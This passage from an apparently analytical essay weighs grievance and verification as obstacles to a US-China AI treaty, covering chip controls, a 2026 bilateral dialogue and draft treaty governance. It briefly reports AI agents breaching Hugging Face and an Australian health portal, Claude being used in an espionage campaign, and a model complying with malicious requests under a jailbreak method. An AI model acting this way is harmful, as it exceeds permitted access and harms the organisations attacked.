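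Manjari Chatterjee Miller's *Wronged by Empire* (2013) examines humiliation inherited by governments. She argues that colonial domination left India and China with a "post-imperial ideology": they want others to recognise them as victims and are especially protective of their territory and status. She compares the language that formerly colonised states and other states use in United Nations speeches, and examines episodes such as the Sino-Indian border talks of 1960 and India's nuclear tests of 1998. Her evidence shows that the language of victimhood is persistent and that officials use it among themselves as well as in public. It is weaker evidence that this sense of victimhood led India or China to give up something valuable, since both also had solid strategic reasons for what they did.

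Majeed, in *Does national humiliation explain why wars break out?*, describes national humiliation as a story as well as a feeling. Governments can make up the story themselves. In 1870 Bismarck edited a telegram so that the Prussian king appeared to have snubbed the French ambassador, and France declared war within a week. The anger in Paris was real even though Bismarck had manufactured the insult, so a grievance that a government creates for its own purposes can still be a cause of war.

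Work on arms-control treaties themselves relies mostly on case studies. *Norm Dynamics in Multilateral Arms Control* (2013), edited by Harald Müller and Carmen Wunderlich, traces changes in the rules on nuclear, chemical, biological and other weapons, and treats disputes about justice as one of the main causes. *Introduction. Justice in Security Negotiations* (Müller and Druckman, 2014) opened a journal issue on the same theme. Nina Tannenwald's *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013) argues that when a treaty seems unfair, support for it weakens and non-nuclear states become less willing to accept further duties.

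The history of the NPT fits Tannenwald's argument quite well. States that resent the treaty have blocked conference documents and resisted stricter inspections, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Unequal terms may therefore do more to block new rules than to make a treaty collapse. An AI treaty would need frequent amendment as the technology changed, so such resistance would harm it more than it would harm a treaty whose rules could stay fixed for fifty years.

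### Verification as the rival explanation

A sceptic would answer that governments complain about dignity whenever they dislike a bargain for other reasons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give the strongest version of this view, although they hardly discuss dignity. They start from the fact that two rivals could usually save a great deal of money by agreeing on the balance of power that an arms race would produce anyway. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why they don't, since a state can prove its honesty by admitting inspectors, but those inspectors may also learn how to attack it.

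Their model has two states. State B can secretly invest in new weapons, and state A can watch for this and reward B for restraint. In each period an attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. Success becomes public at once. A deal creates a total saving S for the two sides, which A can offer to B and withdraw if it catches B cheating. Let G be what B gains by arming successfully, compared with what it would have under punishment. Leaving aside a discount for future payoffs, B keeps its promise if

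(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. If λ is 0.1, k is 2, G is 100 and S is 20, the temptation is 8, and A needs to detect at least one failed attempt in three. If G doubles to 200, the temptation rises to 18, and A needs to detect nearly nine in ten. A's spies and satellites might detect one in three, but B would probably have to admit inspectors for A to detect nine in ten.

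Inspections must also not reveal too much about B's bases, factories or leaders, or A may do better by attacking or racing ahead than by complying. B will therefore accept openness only up to a limit. If that limit is too low to give A the level of detection it needs, no deal is possible, however much both sides would save. If inspections had no military value beyond detecting violations, the model implies that the two sides could always agree, no matter how tempting the weapon was.

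Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm. None of the conditions requires equal limits or duties.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest case. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspections. The office that had hidden weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a laboratory. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had put its own people into earlier inspection teams. Saddam therefore had a good reason to keep inspectors out of places that contained no weapons. American officials mostly took his refusal as proof of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. A government may describe such a refusal as a defence of national dignity, so outsiders can mistake a fear of espionage for pride.

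Coe and Vaynman also offer a different reading of the disarmament talks of the 1930s, which historians often describe as a quarrel over German equality. In their account, the British government resisted inspection of armies and air forces because it feared that France would see how few weapons Britain had and stop relying on British help against Germany. In 1933 a British minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". By contrast, spies and newspapers could follow the construction of battleships without permission, and the naval treaties were the only major success of the period. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 but similar limits succeeded in 1972, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites.

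The contests they examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arms spending over two centuries, but this does not mean that problems with inspection caused 40 per cent of arming.

The theory also explains why states sign treaties better than it explains why they leave them. Battleships were about as easy to monitor in 1934 as in 1922, but Japan gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty. In the model's terms, Japan must have come to expect more from building ships or less from cooperation. Plans for war with the United States or public hatred of the ratio could have caused that change. The model takes the parties' payoffs as given, so it leaves room for humiliation to affect them. Coe and Vaynman also claim that domestic politics obstructs agreements only because monitoring is difficult. American satellites could count Soviet silos well enough in 1972, yet Senator Jackson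 and his allies objected to the lower American number. The Senate approved the agreement anyway, which suggests that resentment without a verification problem was not enough to stop it.

Other power-based accounts emphasize what governments want from the talks. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued several of these at once in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, describes Cold War arms control as partly a way for the two superpowers to contain challenges to their joint dominance. On that reading, the division of states into two classes was one of the benefits that kept Washington and Moscow negotiating. An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) extends the argument about advantage to AI, claiming that China is interested in limits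 because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. China's weaker position is consistent with that motive, but also with a sincere desire for equal treatment.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) develops the verification view for AI by examining how long a country has to respond after its rival secretly resumes work during a pause. A pause can hold only while both countries have time to respond, and this time shrinks as the pause goes on. In the paper's model, both countries gain from a lower risk of catastrophe and lower development costs, while each keeps its existing share of strategic control. Each still has an incentive to cheat, so some of the savings would have to pay for verification. A government that considered its share humiliatingly small would presumably value such a pause less, but the model's payoffs do not include humiliation.

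### Evidence that could separate grievance from power

The two explanations often predict the same event, because states tend to complain about unequal terms when their power is changing. The explanations differ more clearly in the situations below.

| Situation | If grievance is a major cause | If power and monitoring decide |
|---|---|---|
| Two offers leave the same forces in place, but one gives a state a lower rank | The state prefers equal wording and will pay for it | The state is indifferent |
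| Unequal terms that are easy to monitor | More exits than from similar equal treaties | About as many exits |
| Equal terms that are hard to monitor | Governments still agree fairly often | Governments seldom agree |
| Timing of an exit | Follows a slight or a campaign about status | Follows a shift in power or a loss of monitoring |
| Private government papers | Discuss rank and respect | Discuss military gain and detection |

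The evidence from the past century's treaties is mixed. The NPT has survived despite its unequal terms, and equal warhead ceilings did not save New START. Both cases favour the power-based view. In 1934 Japan refused to accept a right to parity that it would promise not to use, which looks more like a concern with status, but its navy also wanted a bigger fleet. Theorists also disagree about whether an equal balance of power helps negotiators. *The Importance of Power Balance in Nuclear Arms Negotiations* uses the Cuban Missile Crisis and the INF Treaty to defend a revised theory in which unequal power can help.

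A better test would code a large set of arms negotiations, including those that failed, for equal terms, fair procedure, ease of monitoring and later shifts in power. Albin and Druckman measured fairness, and Coe and Vaynman examined monitoring. If, in a combined data set, treaties with equal terms lasted longer than unequal ones that were just as easy to monitor and saw the same shift in power, the case for equal terms would be much stronger.

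### Chinese and American opinion on AI limits

Surveys could test the first row of the table for AI, but recent surveys have covered other questions. Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, relied on either governments or companies, and operated either nationally or internationally.

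Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. The preference for international over national regulation was about a quarter as large, and it was absent in the two countries most important to an AI treaty, since Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. This is discouraging but not disastrous, because people in the pooled sample rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale, and support for international rules was stronger for military AI. The experiment did not vary whether the international rules treated countries equally.

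*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the two countries. People in both trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least, with companies, research institutes and the European Union in between. Those who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation had more trust in all of these institutions, including the rival government. Low trust is consistent with either explanation, because someone who distrusts a rival may want reliable inspection, equal treatment or both.

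The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports a survey of 2,506 Chinese adults conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. In it, 57 per cent expected a balanced trade agreement with the United States and only 5 per cent expected China to make great concessions. This is weak evidence that equality matters to them, because they were predicting a balanced agreement rather than demanding one, and the most common reason they gave was that tariffs cost both sides too much. If Washington started a new trade war, 62 per cent wanted China to retaliate even at a cost to its own economy. That willingness to accept losses is better evidence of something beyond economic calculation, though people may also retaliate to deter more tariffs.

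The Carter Center also asked how China should respond to continued American restrictions on chip exports. Forty per cent favoured cutting off exports of rare earths, the metals that electronics and weapons makers need, and 35 per cent favoured more investment in Chinese chips. Only 4 per cent chose negotiation. Respondents chose from a short list that did not include an AI treaty, but the results suggest that using chip supplies to pressure Beijing into signing could make it harder to win support for a treaty in China.

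American polls are better evidence of whether voters would accept losing the lead in AI than of whether they would accept shared limits. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even at the risk of losing that lead. The question was about American rules, so it doesn't show whether voters would accept the same limits as China or let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. An older survey experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, found that messages about an arms race with China mostly changed opinions very little.

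An experiment on treaty terms would need to separate rank from real capacity. It could describe two treaties that both leave the United States with 5 million chips and China with 3 million for ten years. One would write the ratio into the text. The other would recognise the same right for both countries, and each country would separately pledge to stay at its own figure for ten years. Comparing a ratio of 5 million to 3 million with a ceiling of 2 million chips each would not isolate rank, because the equal ceiling would also remove China's military disadvantage. Researchers could vary the strength of inspection independently and ask how many chips respondents would give up to get the equal wording. They would need to put the same questions to officials and military officers in both countries, who know more about the balance of power than the public does and would have to negotiate the terms.

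## 2022–2026: what Washington and Beijing say about equality in AI

Chinese and American officials have argued about equality in AI for several years, mostly in disputes over chips. Beijing says that every country has an equal right to develop the technology and that American export controls deny China that right, while Washington says that the United States must stay ahead. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other about AI accidents, but neither has publicly proposed a limit on AI development that would bind both.

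### The chips China may not buy

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. The rule also covered many chips made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan needed Washington's permission to supply some Chinese customers. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such chips. The earlier aim was to stay a couple of generations ahead. Under the new aim, Chinese progress would be a reason to tighten controls, however far ahead the United States already was. China complained to the World Trade Organization that December, and the United States answered that the organisation could not judge a member's national security.

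The department tightened the limits in October 2023, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese buyers. President Trump loosened them in December 2025, when he agreed to allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, in return for a quarter of the revenue. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the H200 was still the best chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips.

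On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the supply of American chips to foreign data centres that rent them to Chinese companies. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), officials had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside the controls. Under the new rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Running for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would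 deliver about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps an eighth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used to train its 2023 model, GPT-4.

The restriction applies to any customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or 18 other listed countries, with an exception for commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a French and a Chinese company each wanted to rent 1,000 H100s in Japan to design medicines, only the Chinese company's order would trigger the new control. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is a standard Chinese complaint about American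 law that reaches into other countries. It has extra force for people who learned at school about the century of humiliation, when foreign powers placed their own law above China's.

American officials can reply that they have not forbidden China to develop AI, and that no country is obliged to sell its best products to a rival. China also restricts exports when it suits Beijing. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that China had only suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that the suspension would expire in late November. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a right to develop AI includes a right to buy what is needed to develop it. Iran and Pakistan similarly argued that a right to peaceful chemistry included a right to buy chemicals. China's complaint is strongest when the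 United States blocks a deal in a third country even though neither the buyer's government nor the seller's objects to the deal.

China could sincerely resent the ban on better chips as a denial of equal rights, even though Chinese companies have ordered few of the permitted H200s. But those companies also have a commercial reason to avoid a supplier whose government has changed the rules so often.

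### China's claim to equal rights

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules. Under the initiative, all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. The reference to social systems is a reply to the American argument that democracies should lead.

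An equal right to develop AI is compatible with a treaty that bans the same dangerous training for everyone or sets the same ceiling for everyone. It is incompatible with one that holds countries to a fixed, unequal ratio or lets only American companies train the largest models. In this respect, China's claim resembles those Germany made in 1932 and India made in 1998. Like theirs, it leaves open whether the stronger powers should cut back or the others should build up to their level.

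China next took the claim to the United Nations. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, without a vote and with more than 140 sponsors. The resolution called on richer countries to share knowledge and to keep the business environment open and non-discriminatory. In March the Assembly had adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, also without a vote. Neither text is binding, which helps explain why both governments could accept both. The July resolution also shifted the emphasis from rights towards practical help, because a country without reliable electricity can make little use of an equal right to develop AI.

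On 26 July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based there. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He gave few details of how the organisation would make decisions, so it was unclear whether its members would have the equality that China sought for itself.

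By 2026 Chinese officials had a standard formula for relations with Washington. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi describes a relationship "based on respect, fairness and reciprocity". Ambassador Xie Feng used the Chinese word for reciprocity, *duideng*, before a New York audience, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The word can also mean equal footing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent told the same audience he wanted "balance and reciprocity". In American trade policy, reciprocity usually means equal concessions, such as matching tariff cuts. The two governments can therefore agree on reciprocity even if Beijing means equal status and Washington means equal concessions.

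China has consistently said since 2023 that countries have equal rights in AI, but it has not yet had to give anything up for this position. It has not said whether equal rights would bring equal duties. In nuclear talks, it argues that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. If it applied this argument to AI, it would ask the United States to reduce its computing capacity before China accepted any limit.

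### The American case for keeping a lead

The Trump administration stated its aim in the title of its July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*. Vice President J. D. Vance had told a summit in Paris that February that he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. Bessent gave a more defensive reason in November 2026, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best protection against dangerous Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

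The fullest version of the argument comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Its paper *2028*, published in May 2026, urges Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Anthropic thinks these steps could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It argues that governments will quickly put new models to military use and that AI could let the Chinese Communist Party automate repression, which has always depended on human enforcers.

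Anthropic also argues that a clear lead would leave more room for caution about safety, because in a close race companies would hurry out new models and governments would hesitate to regulate. It cites a count that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites an American government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These differences are serious, though one of the rival governments ran the test, and Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict.

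The American lead over China is now much wider in chips than in AI models. Anthropic puts American models "at least several months" ahead and calls the estimates uncertain. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Both estimates change as new models are released, and they cover only models that outsiders can test. Laboratories in both countries now keep some of their best work private. In chips, Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind".

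With a lead of only a few months, the United States has little room to slow down alone. If it paused for six months while China continued at the same pace, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month, while an 18-month lead would shrink to a year. A person can therefore want both a longer lead and slower progress, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appears to. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination within the industry, then global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

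Anthropic's claim that the United States can best engage China on safety when it is far ahead is the weak point. A country with a secure lead may well be more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve the discussions. But the other side must also want an agreement, and China might see a treaty signed when the American advantage is greatest as a way to make that advantage permanent. The United States had its largest nuclear lead in 1946, when the Soviet Union rejected international control. The two countries agreed on their first limits in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles. Better satellites also helped in 1972, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives Washington a reason to doubt that another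 year's lead would by itself get Beijing to sign.

### Would China sign and cheat?

Some American critics reject a treaty altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article from the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, they say, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They say the same thing happened when Germany implemented the Treaty of Versailles and when the Soviet Union signed nuclear agreements. They also think that inspection could not correct the imbalance, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory".

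Dodge and Hochberg support their view of Chinese intentions with China's record in trade agreements and an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In that campaign, a group backed by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. This is good evidence that China will use AI against foreign companies, but weaker evidence of how it would act under a treaty, since no treaty forbids such spying and the United States spies on China too.

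The comparison with Versailles is partly right. Germany cheated, for instance by training pilots in the Soviet Union, but only on a small scale before 1933. The large rearmament came later and was open from 1935. The Allies' main failure was their unwillingness to act on breaches they knew about. An AI treaty modelled on this history would need agreed penalties at least as much as better detection.

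The Soviet record is also mixed. Moscow built a huge secret germ-weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors. Under the INF Treaty, which had many inspectors, it destroyed far more missiles than the United States did. China has admitted international inspectors to its chemical plants since the late 1990s. A government's willingness to cheat seems to depend a good deal on whether it expects to be caught, as Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control predicts.

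A defender of the treaty could also cite the Commerce Department's own rule. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time does not lend itself to inspections or ceilings, yet the department has just set a numerical ceiling on the computing power that foreign data centres may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. It expects suppliers to check who owns their customers and to keep records. Critics could fairly answer that a Malaysian operator has much more to lose by lying to Washington than a Chinese ministry does. But in that case the difficulty is getting inspectors into China rather than measuring computing.

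The speed at which AI can be deployed is a better reason to worry about cheating than the Versailles precedent. Germany needed years to turn trained pilots into an air force. A laboratory that secretly trained a much more capable model could copy it onto thousands of machines within days, so a breach that inspectors found six months late might already have decided the contest.

Dodge and Hochberg are also suspicious of the World AI Cooperation Organization. They think Beijing would use it to set the rules, obtain foreign technology and burden the United States with regulation while China caught up. China would certainly gain from some of that. But whatever China's motive, the United States would not necessarily lose, because a common safety rule could slow both countries and leave the American lead unchanged.

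### One dialogue with two names

Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the agreements late on Friday 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they were a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry called them a "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

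Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He means AI in general, not systems far more capable than humans. The White House said both sides had agreed to use his term, but three days after the announcement Guo still spoke of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). The difference did not harm a promise to hold talks, but it would be more awkward in a treaty, because a ban on "superintelligence" would have to mean the same thing in both languages and either government might see accepting the other's word as a small defeat.

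The incident channel is equal in form, since each country would warn the other, but its effects may be less equal. Most known incidents involved American systems, including one VOA cited, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If companies in both countries had accidents at the same rate but only American companies disclosed them, the United States would send most of the warnings and China would learn more from the exchange. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then need a shared threshold for telling the other side, and technical staff to handle the messages.

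Other analysts disagree about where to put the threshold. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI, and thinks both leaders should quickly hear about anything involving nuclear command. The hardest case falls between her two categories. If an American AI agent accidentally entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would have to decide within hours whether to believe Washington's claim that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

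Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, has drafted a more elaborate proposal with OpenAI's Astra model. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead a permanent dialogue that met four times a year, preferably in Switzerland, with working groups in between. It would cover only dangers that neither country can handle alone, such as accidental nuclear escalation or engineered germs. Equal chairmen and a neutral city would give China visible parity without changing how many chips it has. Bishop wants the Chinese army and security ministry to take part, because civilian regulators could not speak for the military. He doubts that the politics will allow it.

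Chinese scholars quoted in the state press have focused on the chip dispute. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University asks working teams to put the leaders' understandings into practice, and He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization says the United States must deal with the "negative factors" it has introduced. That would make easier access to chips one condition for cooperation on safety. American officials have tried to keep chip access and safety separate.

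### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent set out plans for the next round on 10 November. The two sides would compare how they test advanced models before release, discuss how to keep humans in command, and create the direct channel. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

The rule on rented chips came six days later. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the leaders' consensus, and it also threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xi did not cancel the summit. On 18 November he met Trump at the airport, a courtesy Chinese leaders had almost never shown in nearly five decades, and the next day they talked for an afternoon. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero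 explained the warmth by saying Trump was Xi's "best option" for preventing further controls. A government can evidently tolerate an insult when it still hopes to gain something, and the personal respect the two leaders showed each other probably made that easier.

Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts that call with Trump's rejection of global AI regulation on the same day. Yet on 20 November Trump, who had long said that regulation would help China, told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would apply. When an NBC interviewer asked what minimal guardrails might involve, he said the two leaders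 had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This goes further than Xi and President Biden's November 2024 commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the rule would work. It would apply equally to both countries and require no cuts from either, which made it easy to accept. It would be very hard to check, because an inspector cannot tell from outside whether an officer considered a target or merely pressed a button.

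It is unclear whether the new dialogue held a formal session in Shenzhen. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in a year. Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former official on the National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, both countries have a reason to wait, because each hopes to improve its position relative to the other.

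### Countries outside the bargain

The United States and China have so far discussed AI risks between themselves, although the risks have already reached other countries. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, but Australia has no right to a warning under the new incident channel. Guo has said the United Nations should have a central role in a "fairer and more equitable" system, but China has been willing to settle the first practical arrangements with Washington alone.

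Smaller states have learned most about their position from American chip rules. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, China and other embargoed countries could buy none, and everyone else faced limits, by default about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027. Poland, a NATO member placed in the middle tier, protested. The Trump administration refused to enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

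The replacement rule names fewer countries but describes them in harsher terms. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips because, in the department's view, they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to China. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if those companies meet reporting requirements, so an American firm in Kuala Lumpur can get chips more easily than a Malaysian firm in the same city. The department has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. A week earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

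The suspicion has some basis, because there is good evidence of smuggling through Southeast Asia. But the five countries had no part in writing the rule and receive nothing in return for policing it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least gave non-nuclear states a promise of peaceful nuclear technology and a regular conference where they could raise complaints. Trump made a similar bargain for AI harder to offer when he said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States.

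China can appeal to governments that Washington treats as a smuggling risk by offering them cheap open models and talking of equal rights. Those governments may still hesitate to rely on a second great power that also restricts exports for political ends. Some small states have considerable power in this field. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of their memory. A treaty between Washington and Beijing could not legally bind any of them without their consent, and it would be easy to evade if they withheld it.

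## 2023–2026: who decides under the draft AI treaties

Neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed a binding limit on AI, so the existing drafts come from researchers and campaigners. The drafts would mostly apply the same limits on training to every party. They differ much more over who would change those limits, approve inspections and deal with countries that refuse to join. Since 2023 the drafts have shifted from treaties open to all states on equal terms towards arrangements that the United States and China would run together.

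*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban that any state could join and leaves most decisions to yearly conferences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, produced two drafts in 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published in September to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would create an agency much like the one that enforces the chemical weapons ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), published in November, keeps most of the September draft's articles but puts the United States and China in charge. *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, July 2026), usually called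 Plan A, is a scenario rather than a treaty text. In it, the United States and China regulate their own companies and monitor each other.

| | 2023 compute cap | 2025 book draft | November 2025 draft | Plan A (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state; in force once two ratify | Any state | The US and China lead; others may join | The US and China; others join later |
| Votes | No voting rule | One per party in the conference, one per member in a 15-seat council | The US and China decide by consensus | The US and China agree on the rules; others barely vote |
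| Vetoes | None in the treaty's own bodies | None on ordinary decisions; any party can block an amendment | The US and China have one each | Both must agree before either raises the limit on AI capabilities |
| Inspectors | Left to later talks | Staff of an international agency | American and Chinese inspectors, coordinated by a technical body | Each country audits the other |
| Outsiders | No special rules | Can rarely buy AI chips; risk sabotage or attack | Can rarely buy AI chips; risk sanctions or sabotage | Promised a share of the benefits if they follow the rules |

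### From one vote each to a council of two

Miotti's treaty would come into force 60 days after the second ratification, so Malta and Fiji could legally bring it into force by themselves. This low threshold avoids the problem with the nuclear test-ban treaty, which cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, but it would also let the United States and Britain bind themselves while China went on training larger models. Governments would probably wait for one another, or ratify on condition that their rivals did too.

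The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, but Miotti gives them no voting rule, so the text would not settle a dispute in which a hundred states wanted a lower cap and the United States objected. An international agency could adjust the cap later, but the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating one. Until then they would report their own hardware, and they would still have to agree on how outside evaluators could enter their territory. They would also report anyone they suspected of building dangerous AI to the UN Security Council. The treaty does not rank its parties, but it would depend for enforcement on a body where the United States and China have vetoes.

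The book's draft fills these gaps with an International Superintelligence Agency. Every party has one vote in its conference, which sets overall policy and the budget. An Executive Council of 15 approves inspections and oversees the agency's staff. The council has the same five permanent and ten elected seats as the Security Council, but no member has a veto, and eight votes are enough to approve a challenge inspection.

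The United States and China would together have two of the council's 15 votes, and both could be outvoted on questions they care about intensely. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours on a technical change, such as a lower limit on training runs, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. Much of the burden would fall on the United States, since the Carnegie Endowment reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025. Both countries would also pay a large part of the budget, because contributions would follow the United Nations scale.

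*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets any single party block an amendment to the main text. The permanent members could therefore keep their seats for as long as they liked, but even one small state could stop them from gaining a veto later.

Great powers have resisted terms like these before. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto over punishment for nuclear violations because the United States could count on a majority. Today neither the United States nor China could be sure of the eight votes needed for a majority on a council of 15.

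Scher and colleagues responded to this problem by starting the council with only the United States and China. Both must agree to every positive decision, and each can veto the technical staff's decisions. The director-general can tighten a limit at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. Scher and colleagues argue that power over the agreement should reflect geopolitical realities, and that changes will be quicker if fewer governments have to consent.

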